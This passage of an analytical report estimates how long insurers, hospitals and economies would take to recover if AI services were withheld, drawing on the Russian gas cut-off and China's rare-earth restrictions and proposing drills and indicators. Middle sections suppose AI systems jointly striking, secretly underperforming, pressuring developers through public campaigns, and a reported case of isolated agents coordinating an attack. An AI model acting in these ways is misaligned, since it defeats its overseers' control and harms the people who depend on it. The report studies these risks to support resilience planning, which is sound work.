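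"Works" in the table means the route is open, though it may still be slow. An open model needs new prompts, testing and security approval, just as another provider's model does. The insurer also takes on jobs its provider used to do, such as keeping the servers running, fixing security holes and noticing when answers get worse. A handful of engineers might be enough for one insurer, but if every insurer needed them in the same month, most could not hire any. Hosting companies would ease that shortage, because one team can run the same model for hundreds of customers.

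Users can prepare by sending a small share of their real work to an open model all the time. If the insurer used one for 5% of its claims, the contract, prompts and approvals would stay up to date, and its staff would already know how the model behaves. After a cut-off, it would need to raise that share to 60% of its normal claims, 12 times as many, to provide minimum service. Using the open model all the time costs more than just naming it in an emergency plan, and the insurer would still have to find the extra machines.

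### Could a withholder reach the copy?

A supplier cannot remotely switch off a model, even a closed one, that runs on machines it has no connection to. In the court case over Anthropic's designation, the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military's version of Claude after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The appeals court upheld the designation partly because Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, send updates. A customer that refuses updates keeps a working model but goes without improvements and security fixes.

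A government can forbid companies to use an open model even though it can't delete every copy, and a regulated insurer would obey. In the same way, the Pentagon's order made contractors stop using Claude on defence work even though Anthropic was still willing to sell it to them. If an insurer's emergency plan depends on a Chinese open model, the insurer's own government could ban that model, possibly during the same dispute that had cut off its American provider. Keeping tested copies of two open models from different countries would be safer.

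A joint refusal by AI systems could include the insurer's own copy of a model. The other remaining risk is that developers stop publishing the weights of new models, which would affect users more slowly because they would keep the copies they already had. The insurer could still settle ordinary claims with an old model for years, as long as it updated the prompts when its policies or the law changed. Fraud would be harder to detect, because people making false claims would have newer models than the insurer.

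## Does a longer lag give the withholder more leverage?

A longer substitution lag gives a withholder more leverage only if the withholder can hold out long enough to cause the extra harm, or if its customers believe it can. If customers need two years to replace a supplier that can hold out for only six weeks, the long lag gives the supplier much less leverage than it might seem to. But customers who fear a long lag may make concessions even when the real lag is short, as happened when Germany depended on Russian gas.

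### A demand worth 20 billion

Suppose a group of AI suppliers cuts off an industry and demands something that would cost the industry $20 billion and earn the suppliers the same amount. The industry's losses start at $2 billion a week and fall steadily to zero over the lag. They average $1 billion a week, so each additional week of lag adds $1 billion to the total loss.

If the industry consists of firms like Office A, which took six weeks to recover, it loses $6 billion by refusing to pay, so it should refuse. If its firms are like Office B, which took 21 months (about 91 weeks), it loses $91 billion, and paying becomes tempting. These estimates assume that losses fall steadily, but Office B was 70 handlers short for a year and 50 short for another nine months. If its losses were proportional to the shortage, the industry total would be about $160 billion.

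These totals assume that the suppliers withhold until the lag is over. If they give up after D weeks of a lag of T weeks, the industry's loss in billions is:

loss = 2 × (D − D² / 2T)

A six-week cut-off costs $6 billion with a six-week lag and about $11.6 billion with a 91-week lag. The loss less than doubles, although the lag is about 15 times as long, because the service returns while most of the industry still needs it.

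The suppliers lose money too, but they don't need to hold out for all 91 weeks to have leverage. If withholding costs them $0.3 billion a week, lasting 91 weeks would cost about $27 billion, which is more than they are demanding, so the industry might reasonably take a threat to hold out that long as a bluff. But by the formula above, the industry's losses pass $20 billion in the eleventh week, when the suppliers have lost only about $3 billion. An industry that expects them to last three months therefore has a reason to pay at once.

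The industry's position improves as it waits. It can't recover what it has already lost, so each week it should compare the demand with the losses still to come. After about 48 weeks, the remaining losses fall below the $20 billion demand and the industry will no longer pay. Suppliers who know this have no reason to continue past week 48. An industry that knows they will stop then has no reason to pay in week 47, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week, back to the first day. If both sides knew all the figures, the threat would fail. In practice, neither side knows the other's losses, and a supplier may accept a loss to show that it carries out its threats.

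Paying has another drawback. It doesn't shorten the lag, so the suppliers could make the same demand again next year.

### Who can afford to withhold?

An AI company can cut off one customer cheaply because it can sell the spare capacity to others. But a single customer can usually switch to another provider, as Cursor could when OpenAI decided to stop supplying it. Cutting off every customer would do more damage, but the company would lose its income while still paying for staff and computers. It might also lose many customers for good, since a firm that has spent months building a replacement has little reason to come back.

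A company has the most leverage over a customer that depends on it alone, as the Pentagon depended on Anthropic for its classified systems. But such a customer may be able to retaliate, as the Pentagon did when it dropped Anthropic.

Governments can hold out longer because the companies they give orders to bear most of the direct losses. China restricted its rare earth exports for about five years. But the US order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, so a government that can hold out won't necessarily choose to.

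AI systems have no wages to lose or rent to pay, so if they jointly refused to work, how long they held out would depend on whether their developers could get them working again or replace them.

### Could AI systems keep up a strike?

Human strikers can stay at home, but an AI model runs on a company's computers. If it refuses to work, the company can stop it and restore a copy from a backup. The striking models would then have to win over the restored copies or find people willing to help them.

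Coordination is another obstacle. A company may run thousands of copies, or instances, of a model at once. An instance has little ability to make its goals last beyond its current task, and it may have no way to signal a strike to the others. A message on an outside website would help only if many instances read it.

More capable systems are already overcoming part of the coordination problem. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is evidence that agents can coordinate, but not that they would strike, because they were pursuing a task together rather than refusing one. Agents that work for weeks and keep notes could probably also keep a goal for longer.

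Backups should remain an obstacle for longer, because they depend on who controls the computers and not on how clever the model is. They would become less useful if companies let AI systems manage them. They would also fail if the willingness to strike came from training, because every saved copy of that model would share it. The company would then have to retrain the model or return to an older one, which might be good enough for minimum service, as argued in the previous section.

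In the example, even customers with a 91-week lag would lose only about $2 billion if a company could restore a working model in a week. A long human lag would therefore matter much less in an AI strike than it first appears, unless the developers had lost control of their machines or had no older model that would cooperate.

An AI could also put pressure on its developer without a strike, for example by persuading a few well-known bloggers that the company had lied to it and asking them to call for a boycott. People would then be withholding their money, and a long lag would protect the company, because customers who can't work without its AI would lose too much by joining in. A successful campaign might also be hard to repeat, since AI companies would probably train later models to be more submissive.

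### What a deal with an AI assumes

Some AI safety researchers propose offering AI systems rewards for cooperation. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes offers of money or computing time to a model that does its job in good faith or reveals its own misbehaviour. The proposal assumes an AI that could try to seize power but could not be sure of succeeding. Such an AI might prefer a modest, reliable reward to the risk of trying.

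The proposal doesn't require a long substitution lag, because the AI's bargaining power would come from the damage it could do and from what it knows about its own behaviour. A longer lag could still let the AI ask for a larger payment. Its developer would lose little by refusing to pay if people could take over the AI's work next week, but would lose more if they needed 21 months.

Researchers hope that payment might persuade an AI to stop hiding its abilities and work as well as it can. This kind of deal comes closer to settling a strike. Hidden underperformance is a form of withholding that could last a long time, because customers would not know they needed a substitute. The Finnish accounting firm took about a year to notice that part of its work was missing, even though nobody was hiding it.

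A strike settlement would also be hard to enforce. A developer that reached an agreement with one instance could not be sure that the others would keep it, and the agreement would be worth little if most of them stayed on strike. The AI would also have reason to distrust the developer, because researchers often deceive models in tests.

It is also unclear what an AI would want. Transformer describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus a way to object to tasks. They sometimes also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. The model took the offer more than 75% of the time, but the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to pass its objection to Fish did. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood, argues that an AI only has to act as if it can make deals, whether or not it has feelings.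 That is a reasonable standard, but this experiment provides little evidence that money would end an AI strike.

### Did Russia's leverage come from a real lag?

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany was buying about 55% of its gas from Russia and had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by sea. Economists disagreed about how much a cut-off would cost. Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022), in *What if?*, forecast that GDP would fall by 0.5% to 3%. Krebs (2022) forecast a fall of 3.2% to 8% in his baseline scenario, and less if Germany could easily buy gas elsewhere. In their Brookings paper, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann attribute a forecast of 12% to Krebs. That figure may include effects that his baseline leaves out.

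As the first section described, the German economy did not collapse. Industry used 26% less gas and households 17% less. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by as much as 20%, but industrial production as a whole fell only slightly. Firms could import products that take a lot of gas to make, so a shortage in one industry did not have to stop production in the industries that use its products.

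GDP makes the adjustment look easier than it was for workers. Their real wages fell more in 2022 than in any other year since records began in 1950, although gas prices had started to rise sharply well before the cut-off. Geerolf (2023) argues in *The "Baqaee-Farhi Approach" and a Russian Gas Embargo* that the low forecasts came from a method biased towards small effects. The outcome can't fully settle that argument, because nobody knows how much Germany would have grown with Russian gas. But a 12% loss is very hard to believe, since it implies the economy would otherwise have grown by about 12%.

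Russia's threat had an effect before the gas stopped. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann write that the German government kept importing because it feared an economic catastrophe. Many people also thought that Germany was softer on sanctions and slower to support Ukraine, partly because it feared Russia would cut off the gas in retaliation. Yet the three economists calculate that a cut-off at the end of March 2022 would still have left Germany's gas stores about 25% full after the following winter. If they are right, Russia gained leverage mainly because German leaders expected a much longer lag than a cut-off would have caused.

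Business leaders had encouraged that fear. Some may have been lobbying, but others may have made an honest mistake. An engineer may be right that a particular furnace can't run without gas, but the country can still import the glass. AI users could make the same mistake by judging a whole industry's lag from the one task nobody can do by hand.

Before it makes a threat, a withholder can also lengthen the lag. In 2021, the Russian company Gazprom kept Germany's largest gas storage site almost empty, and Russia held back almost 20% of its usual pipeline deliveries to Europe. An AI supplier could do something similar by offering discounts to customers who retire their old software.

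### How far does the gas case apply to AI?

Moll, Schularick and Zachmann use a simple model to show why a little flexibility matters. In the model, gas makes up 1% of the economy's inputs. A 20% cut in gas would reduce output by 20% if firms could not replace any of it, but by only 2.7% if they could substitute other inputs slightly, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.05.

That result depends on the size of the cut. With the same elasticity, the paper's equation implies that output would fall by about 36% if the gas supply halved, and to zero if it stopped. Germany avoided a cut that deep through imports, but an industry facing correlated withholding might not be able to avoid one.

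Firms can replace a lost input more easily when they have more time. A glassmaker probably can't switch a furnace from gas to oil overnight, but at least one German firm managed it when it had longer. If the elasticity rose to 0.25, losing half the gas would reduce output by about 2% in the model, rather than 36%. It is unclear how long an industry that lost AI services would take to become that flexible if it had to train people first.

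### China's rare-earth restrictions

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in magnets, electronics and catalysts. In 2010, after a territorial dispute with Japan, China tightened its export limits on them. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that prices rose 10- to 45-fold and stayed high for about five years. China had a near-monopoly on most of the metals, and new mines take a long time to build. China relaxed the restrictions in 2015, after a World Trade Organization ruling.

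Manufacturers adapted by finding ways to use rare earths more efficiently or do without them. Alfaro and colleagues found a surge in patents for such improvements outside China. Industries outside China that relied heavily on rare earths also increased their exports faster than other industries. An industry that was one standard deviation more dependent than average gained an extra 0.35 percentage points of export growth a year. In China, the industries that used the most rare earths became less productive relative to others.

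These comparisons are between industries, so they can't show that other countries ended up richer because of the restrictions. Alfaro and colleagues use a model to estimate the overall effect. In the model, China gains a lot from restricting exports and other countries lose considerably when technology can't change, but when firms can innovate, the losses elsewhere almost disappear and China's gain is modest. In *Market structure and economic sanctions*, Gholz and Hughes (2021) likewise use the 2010 episode to argue that estimates of what sanctions cost are unreliable if they ignore how markets adjust.

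In April 2025, China suspended exports of some rare earths and magnets after the United States raised its tariffs. The 2010 crisis had brought five years of high prices, so markets were slower to undermine this kind of leverage than Human Progress argues. China still had about 60% of the world's mining and 90% of its processing in 2023. Buyers had adapted enough to get through the first crisis, but China could still make the threat again 15 years later.

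### Can people replace a skill as they replace a metal?

A manufacturer short of rare earths can use up its stocks, buy from another country or redesign its product. An insurer short of claims handlers can do roughly the same by calling on its recall pool, sending claims to another firm or no longer checking the small ones. Unlike stored metal, though, a recall pool becomes less useful over time as its members forget the work and retire.

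Money also does less to speed up training than to bring in new supplies or substitutes for a material. High prices reward anyone who opens a mine or invents a new magnet, wherever they are, while high wages would attract trainee claims handlers but would not produce the people to teach them. Engineers looking for substitutes in 2010 could also use all of their normal tools, whereas researchers trying to replace an AI after a widespread cut-off might have to work without it.

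Skill is easier to reproduce than metal because people who learn it can teach others, as at Office B. AI is even easier to reproduce. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that human expertise takes years to train, while an AI system can be copied for the cost of the computing. The lag could therefore be very short if customers still have one working model to copy, and very long if they have none.

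A threat gives customers time to prepare. If Office B hears the suppliers' demand a year before the cut-off and starts training immediately, its lag falls from 91 weeks to 39. Its ten handlers can teach full-time during that year because the AI is still settling the claims. If a self-hosted model cuts the lag to eight weeks, refusing costs much less than paying the $20 billion demanded. A withholder would do better to cut off the service without warning, but it has to state its demand to collect a payment.

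Preparation costs money every year, though, and customers may lose interest once the danger seems to have passed. Kulveit and colleagues expect "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers invest less in skills that they think AI will soon take over. This could lengthen the lag even before an AI starts doing the job, unless firms and workers fear losing AI as strongly as they expect to use it.

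### Would dependence give AI systems decisive power?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society without any AI strike or coordinated seizure of power. Companies and governments currently need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to look after people's interests. The paper compares a future in which AI fills these roles with "rentier states", which get their income from sources such as oil and can give less attention to their citizens.

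The substitution lag helps explain how leverage could shift from workers to whoever can withhold AI. A trade union's strike threat is strong when its members are hard to replace. As AI improves, an employer can replace them faster, so the union loses leverage. As the employer then lets its trained staff go, replacing the AI takes longer, so anyone who can withhold it gains leverage.

AI systems could benefit from a longer lag without threatening anyone. Suppose a regulator discovers a fault in a widely used AI system and expects it to cause $20 billion of harm. If users could replace the system in six weeks, switching it off would cost $6 billion, and the regulator should do so. If they needed 21 months, switching it off would cost $91 billion, and the regulator might leave the faulty system running. This is a stronger reason to worry about dependence than the possibility of an AI strike,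 because backups don't help if every available copy has the same fault.

The regulator could instead keep the system running while users trained people or tested another model, then switch it off when the lag was short enough. That would work for an ordinary fault, but less well if the AI was deliberately undermining the replacement. Even then, a lag of 21 months is not permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of human influence as permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore it, and a society that can still train people has a realistic way to do so.

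Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), written for RAND, an American research organisation, models a different route to dominance. One of two economies gets a head start in AI that can do all human work. The leader may use its extra income to buy more computers, run more AI and improve it faster. If these effects are strong enough, the gap keeps growing and the follower can't realistically catch up.

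In about half of Sytsma's 4,000 simulations, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the early lead faded. These shares are not probabilities, because he drew many of the model's values from wide ranges that he considered plausible. One of those values determines whether a lead in AI technology is self-reinforcing. About five-eighths of that value's range makes the lead self-reinforcing. This choice of range alone produces many runaway leads, and 96% of the 100-fold gaps came from simulations with a self-reinforcing lead.

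Sytsma also tested a form of withholding in which the follower restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and other supplies once the leader was five times richer. Medium-strength restrictions prevented 68% of the 100-fold gaps when the technological lead was not self-reinforcing, but only 6% when it was. Acting earlier generally worked better. Withholding may therefore become less effective as the target grows, even if the target has no other supplier.

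Sytsma states that a decisive economic advantage is "not a claim about coercive dominance". The model has no sales of AI services between the two economies, so it can't show what would happen if the leader cut the follower off. It does suggest that a much richer economy could keep such a threat going. An economy 100 times richer than its target could lose $0.3 billion a week for years with little effect, so the target would have to take the whole $91 billion loss seriously. AI systems could hold out that long only if they themselves controlled the money and the computers, and Sytsma's model assumes that people do not lose control of AI systems.

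## Which indicators would show how much fallback capacity is left?

The most direct indicator is how long an organisation takes to reach minimum service in an unannounced AI-off drill. In 2022 Germany kept buying Russian gas partly because its leaders greatly overestimated how long the country would take to recover from a cut-off. An organisation that has timed its own recovery is less likely to overestimate or underestimate it.

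A drill can only measure a lag shorter than the drill. If the insurer switches its AI off for two days and does not reach 600 claims a day in that time, it learns that its lag is longer than two days, but not whether the lag is a week or a year.

Drills can also give very late warning. Suppose an office needs 80 trained handlers for minimum service and has 100, but loses ten a year and trains six. It will have enough people to pass a yearly drill for five years, then fail in the sixth. Anyone who compared the number of trainees with the number of leavers would see the problem in the first year.

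### How to run a drill safely

During a drill, the insurer could leave its agents running in the background and hide their output from the handlers. If an urgent claim gets stuck, the person in charge can release the agent's answer and pay the customer. That person should decide beforehand what would end the drill, such as an urgent claim waiting more than a day. The insurer should also avoid holding the drill in the week after a storm.

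A hospital can measure how fast and how accurately its doctors work alone by having them read each scan and record a finding before they see the AI's reading. The patient still benefits from the AI because the doctor sees its reading before the patient gets a result.

Only a few people should know the date of a drill, because staff who know it can clear the queue the day before, cancel leave and print out whatever they expect to need. Managers could compromise by announcing that a drill will happen sometime in the next three months.

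Some staff will open a chatbot on their phones during the drill, just as Italians turned to VPNs when their country blocked ChatGPT. The insurer therefore has to block other AI services as well as its own agents, including any AI inside software that it bought for another purpose. This may reveal dependencies that nobody had listed. The insurer should leave security software running, since disabling it could let in an intruder.

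Small drills are safer, but they can overstate an organisation's fallback capacity. Suppose the insurer still has 50 handlers, who can each settle five claims a day by hand. It removes the AI from a tenth of its claims, 100 a day, and gives them to 12 handlers. They settle 60, so the insurer passes the minimum service level for a tenth of its business. In a real cut-off, it would need 120 handlers to meet the same minimum across the whole business. A fair test would have given the 100 claims to five people, a tenth of its handlers, who would have settled 25.

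### What to record

The clock should stop only when the insurer has settled 600 claims a day correctly for several days running. An experienced handler should check a sample of the decisions afterwards, because a decision that differs from the AI's isn't necessarily wrong.

Observers should also note what held people up. A handler may settle nothing because they lack permission to approve a payment or because they can't recognise a fraudulent invoice. A manager can grant the permission in an afternoon, but the skill may take months to learn. An organisation that fails its first drill because of missing permissions and passwords may therefore have a fairly short lag once it has sorted them out.

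Who did the work also matters. If two of the 50 handlers did all the difficult fraud checks, the insurer's lag depends on whether those two are at work when the AI stops.

### Why one day is too short

At minimum service the insurer settles 600 of each day's 1,000 claims, so 400 join the queue. Suppose one in five waiting customers rings each day and each call takes five minutes. On the first day that is 80 calls, which one person can answer. After 20 working days, 8,000 customers are waiting and 1,600 of them ring each day, which takes about 17 people to handle. If those 17 come from the 120 handlers, output drops to about 515 claims a day, which is below minimum service. A one-day drill would not reveal this drop because the queue would still be short.

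It would also miss fatigue. People who work ten hours instead of eight can do a quarter more work for a day or two, so an insurer that handles 600 claims this way can handle only 480 at normal hours.

A month-long drill across the whole company would be expensive and hard on customers. The insurer could instead have one small team work without AI for a month, which would show how output changes as people tire. It could also run a one-day drill for the whole department that begins with a month's backlog of old claims and includes a stream of practice phone calls.

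Drills may preserve skill as well as measure it. In simulations by Park and colleagues, periodic AI failures left people 2.7 times as capable. But a one-day drill each year takes up only 0.4% of working time, far less than people needed to stay resilient in those simulations. A yearly drill can therefore measure skill, but staff need much more practice between drills to maintain it.

### Seven indicators to use alongside drills

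| Indicator | What it measures | Who could collect it | How early it warns | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided performance on sampled tasks | Whether current staff can still do the work | Employers, professional bodies | Months or years ahead | Easy cases and volunteers raise the score |
| Qualified staff and recall pool, by time since last practice | How many people could take over, and how much refreshing they need | Employers, licensing bodies | Years ahead | Former staff may refuse, or be on several lists |
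| Yearly trainee completions against need | Whether newcomers are replacing leavers | Employers, colleges, licensing bodies | Years ahead | Trainees may have qualified with AI help |
| Manual throughput against current volume | How much of today's work people could do | Employers | Months or years ahead, as volume grows | A picked team works faster than the average |
| Share of essential tasks with a staffed and exercised manual path | Which tasks would stop | Employers, regulators | From the day a path closes | A high share can hide one fatal gap |
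| Tested time to switch provider | How soon another AI could take over | Employers, regulators | Little warning, since contracts can change overnight | The backup may have no room if everyone switches |
| Work able to run on self-hosted models | How much would survive correlated withholding | Employers, regulators | Months ahead, as tasks get harder | The model may work but lack enough machines |

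An employer can collect several of these indicators during normal work. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes a suitable case in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). A large international insurer eliminated about 400,000 instances of manual processing in 2025. In one process, its underwriters receive about 4,000 requests a month to assess a possible client. They used to take a day to handle a simple request and two or three days for a complex one. An AI system now drafts the assessment in about 45 seconds, and the underwriters review it.

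These are waiting times, so they don't show how many underwriters the insurer would need without the AI. If each assessment took an hour of work, 4,000 a month would take about 25 people. The insurer could measure the actual time by having underwriters write one assessment in 50 without seeing the draft, which would also test their unaided skill. That would be 80 assessments a month, or about half of one person's time. The insurer would have to choose the 80 at random, or the underwriters would probably end up with the simple ones.

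Approval records take even less effort to collect, because the software already keeps them. The FSB suggests investigating staff who consistently approve what an AI agent recommends without changing anything. These staff may have stopped checking, or the AI may have improved and left them less to correct. To tell the difference, the insurer could plant cases with known errors, much as Shelby recommends testing models on cases with known answers. If 50 handlers get two planted errors each and catch 90 of the 100 one year but 60 the next, they are checking less carefully or have lost some of the skill. Someone has to remove the planted claims before the insurer pays them.

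A recall list should show when each person last did the work, and somebody has to keep it up to date. The insurer could call ten randomly chosen former handlers each year and ask whether they would come back and whether another employer is also relying on them.

### How concentrated are the providers?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. If four AI providers have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is:

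40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the chance that two randomly chosen pieces of work depend on the same provider. Here, that chance is 30%.

Now suppose that the two largest providers rent their machines from the same data-centre operator. If the operator withdraws, both stop, so for this purpose they count as one provider with 70% of the market:

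70² + 20² + 10² = 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400

The chance that two pieces of work depend on the same company has risen to 54%, even though the customers' contracts haven't changed. If all four providers are in one country, the index for a government order that covers all of them is 10,000. It is therefore worth calculating the index separately for models, data centres and countries.

The index doesn't measure spare capacity. If the data-centre operator's withdrawal removes 70% of the market, and the two remaining providers were already running at 80% of capacity, together they can do only 37.5% of the original work, by the formula used earlier for switching providers.

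A market index also shows little about a particular customer. An organisation that uses one provider for everything has an index of 10,000 for its own work, even if the market has 20 providers of equal size. It should calculate its own index from its essential tasks instead of its spending, because a cheap model may be doing the one task that all the others depend on.

### What do regulators already collect?

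Financial authorities have begun to monitor dependence on AI, but they mostly measure how much firms use AI and who supplies it. For the FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), 28 authorities answered a survey about their methods. Most collect data on AI adoption, usually by surveying firms. Fewer than half collect it every year, and none more often. The FSB found little evidence that authorities were assessing in depth how easily firms could replace an AI service.

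The British survey of financial firms is among the most informative indicators. According to the FSB, third parties implemented 33% of the firms' AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of the model suppliers that firms named, up from 18%, and the top three cloud suppliers accounted for about three quarters of the cloud suppliers named.

These figures put only loose limits on the concentration index. A top-three share of 44% is consistent with an index anywhere from about 650 to about 1,900, depending on how the market is divided. The index for cloud services must be at least about 1,900, so the supply of cloud services is probably more concentrated than the supply of models. However, the figure for models counts how often firms named a supplier, not how much work the supplier did.

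The FSB also proposes indicators that authorities could collect, including the time and cost of switching between AI services, the number of competing providers, the share of AI applications that run outside a firm's own premises, and exposure to AI services in particular countries. A regulator could use these to estimate the AI routes in the lag calculation fairly well, but none of the FSB's indicators measures how many people could still do the work, or how well.

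In June 2026 the FSB proposed, in a draft list of sound practices, that firms using AI for important, high-risk work plan how they would leave an AI provider. The plan may include another provider or "the ability to continue providing a given AI-enabled service manually". The FSB doesn't specify how many staff manual service would take or how often they should practise. It also suggests joint exercises with AI providers, which could simulate a withdrawal of service. The practices are voluntary, and the FSB (2026) planned to publish a final version later in the year.

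British financial firms can use a shared library of disaster scenarios, which added AI scenarios in 2026. The FSB describes one in which a criminal uses AI to create fake staff accounts and steal money. This would test a firm's defences, but a firm could pass without knowing whether its staff can work without its own AI.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to financial firms since January 2025 and covers AI systems that support financial services. As Shelby describes it, firms must keep an inventory of their technology and what it depends on, report incidents, plan for continuity, test their resilience and manage the risks from suppliers. Authorities also oversee the most critical technology suppliers. A regulator could use the inventories to find out how many firms depend on the same model. It would have to ask for the results of exercises run with the AI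 switched off to learn how long those firms would take to recover.

Australia's health regulators set standards for how recently practitioners must have practised. A similar rule for AI-assisted work would have to specify unaided practice, because someone who approves an AI's drafts all year is practising every day but not doing the work they would have to do if the AI were withheld. The interval would also have to vary by task, since some skills fade much faster than others.

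Outages provide some evidence without a drill. The FSB cites a working paper that found links between ChatGPT outages and changes in trading volume and prices on financial markets. A firm could record which work stopped in each outage and what staff did next. Most staff will have waited, but the record would at least show where the firm was using AI.

### Scoring two organisations

Suppose a benefits office uses AI agents to decide applications and a hospital group uses AI to read scans. These figures are invented. The percentages in the second, third and fourth rows are shares of what each organisation needs for minimum service.

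| Indicator | Benefits office | Scan department |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy on sampled cases (90% required) | 92% | 95% |
| Manual output from current staff | 75% | 60% |
| Recall pool | 50% | 10% |
| Trainees minus leavers, per year | 10% | 5% |
| Essential tasks with an exercised manual path | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tested time to switch provider | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Output from a self-hosted model | none | none |

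If one provider withdraws, the scan department recovers in two weeks and the benefits office in six. The scan department also has more accurate staff and a way to do every task manually, so it looks better prepared.

If all the AI providers stop at once, the order reverses. Suppose half of each recall pool agrees to return. The benefits office then has 75% plus 25% of the staff it needs for minimum service, which it can provide after a six-week refresher. But nobody there can work out back payments by hand, and the office needs six months to write a procedure and train people to use it. The whole service has to wait for its slowest essential task, so the lag is six months.

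The scan department has 60% plus 5% of the capacity it needs, which leaves it 35% short. Training enough people to close that gap would take seven years at 5% a year, and three and a half even at twice that rate.

The benefits office could reduce its lag from six months to six weeks by practising one task. The scan department can't shorten its lag as easily through training, but a self-hosted model that could read 35% of the scans needed for minimum service would cover the shortfall. If the department already had the machines and had tested the model, its lag would probably fall to weeks. If AI systems jointly refused to work, including the hospital's own copy, the lag would still be years.

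The lag is likely to last weeks if current staff and a recently practised recall pool can cover every essential task, or if a tested AI route still works after the withdrawal. It is likely to last months if one task has no manual path but the organisation still has people who could rebuild one, or if a single training course would fill the gap. It is likely to last years if the gap is too big for the recall pool, training is slow, and no AI route is left.

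An average would hide most of this. The benefits office has manual paths for 90% of its essential tasks, but the one task without a path determines its lag. Averages mislead even when every task has a path. If each of ten paths has a 90% chance of working, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten work is about 35%. An organisation should report its weakest essential task by name, as well as any average.

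### Has anyone validated a threshold?

No threshold in the works discussed here has been checked against how long real organisations took to recover. Park and colleagues' critical value of 0.85 for AI capability comes from simulations and would make a poor warning threshold. They estimate that GPT-4 had already passed it in March 2023, so every organisation with access to a leading model would have been under warning for more than three years, regardless of what its staff could do.

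Shelby sorts AI dependencies into four tiers, from critical ones with no fallback to minor ones that are easy to replace, but acknowledges that the thresholds between them still need calibrating. The FSB lists indicators but doesn't say at what level an authority should worry. Competition authorities use cut-offs for the concentration index to judge whether a merger would harm competition, not to estimate how long customers would take to recover.

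A regulator could test the indicators by collecting them from 50 firms, running an unannounced drill at each, and checking which indicators had predicted the recovery times. This would work for recoveries that take days or weeks. No regulator would let a drill run for two years, so estimates of the longest recovery times will have to rely on training records and on rare cases such as the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike.

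In the meantime, an organisation can compare its current results with its past ones. If its handlers settled 400 claims in last year's drill and 300 in this year's, it can tell that its position is getting worse without a validated threshold. Minimum service is also a natural pass mark for the drill, because it is the level that other people need.

### What would it cost, and how could firms cheat?

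If each of the insurer's 50 handlers worked unaided for one day in 20, the practice would take the time of two and a half full-time staff. One day in five, as Park and colleagues simulated, would take the time of ten. Either amount is modest for a service that people can't do without, but hard to justify for one that could stop for a month without much harm. Shelby likewise recommends regular tests for critical services and only light monitoring for minor ones.

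The cost of collecting the data is a fair concern. GFMA (2026), a trade association for financial firms, supports the FSB's draft practices but doesn't want supervisors to turn them into prescriptive requirements. It also asks the FSB to make clear that firms can use their existing risk frameworks. GFMA has an interest in keeping any new rules loose because its members would have to pay for them, but reusing existing records is sensible. The FSB reports that some large banks already keep a central inventory of their AI uses, listing the purpose, risk and responsible staff for each. A bank could add the date people last did the work without AI, how much of it they completed and how many took part.

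Short questionnaires may also produce better data. One authority told the FSB that it got a very high response rate to a voluntary survey because the questions were simple. However, firms that have let their manual processes lapse have the most reason not to answer a voluntary survey.

Firms could cheat on drills by tipping off staff, picking their best team, choosing easy cases or setting the minimum level of service very low. They could also count a meeting about a cut-off as a drill. A regulator could prevent much of this by choosing the date, task and staff itself, and by asking the people who depend on the service what the minimum should be. Some attempts to look good would do no harm. If a manager hires 20 handlers just to pass next year's drill, the insurer still has 20 more handlers, as long as it keeps them afterwards.

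Publishing the results would help customers choose a resilient insurer, but it would also show a withholder which firms would take longest to recover and so might pay the most. Regulators could publish figures for the whole industry and keep each firm's results confidential. Just over half of the supervisors in the FSB's survey that collect AI data already publish combined findings. A combined figure could still encourage a withholder if it showed that the whole industry would need years to recover, though the lack of fallback capacity would then be a more serious problem than its disclosure.
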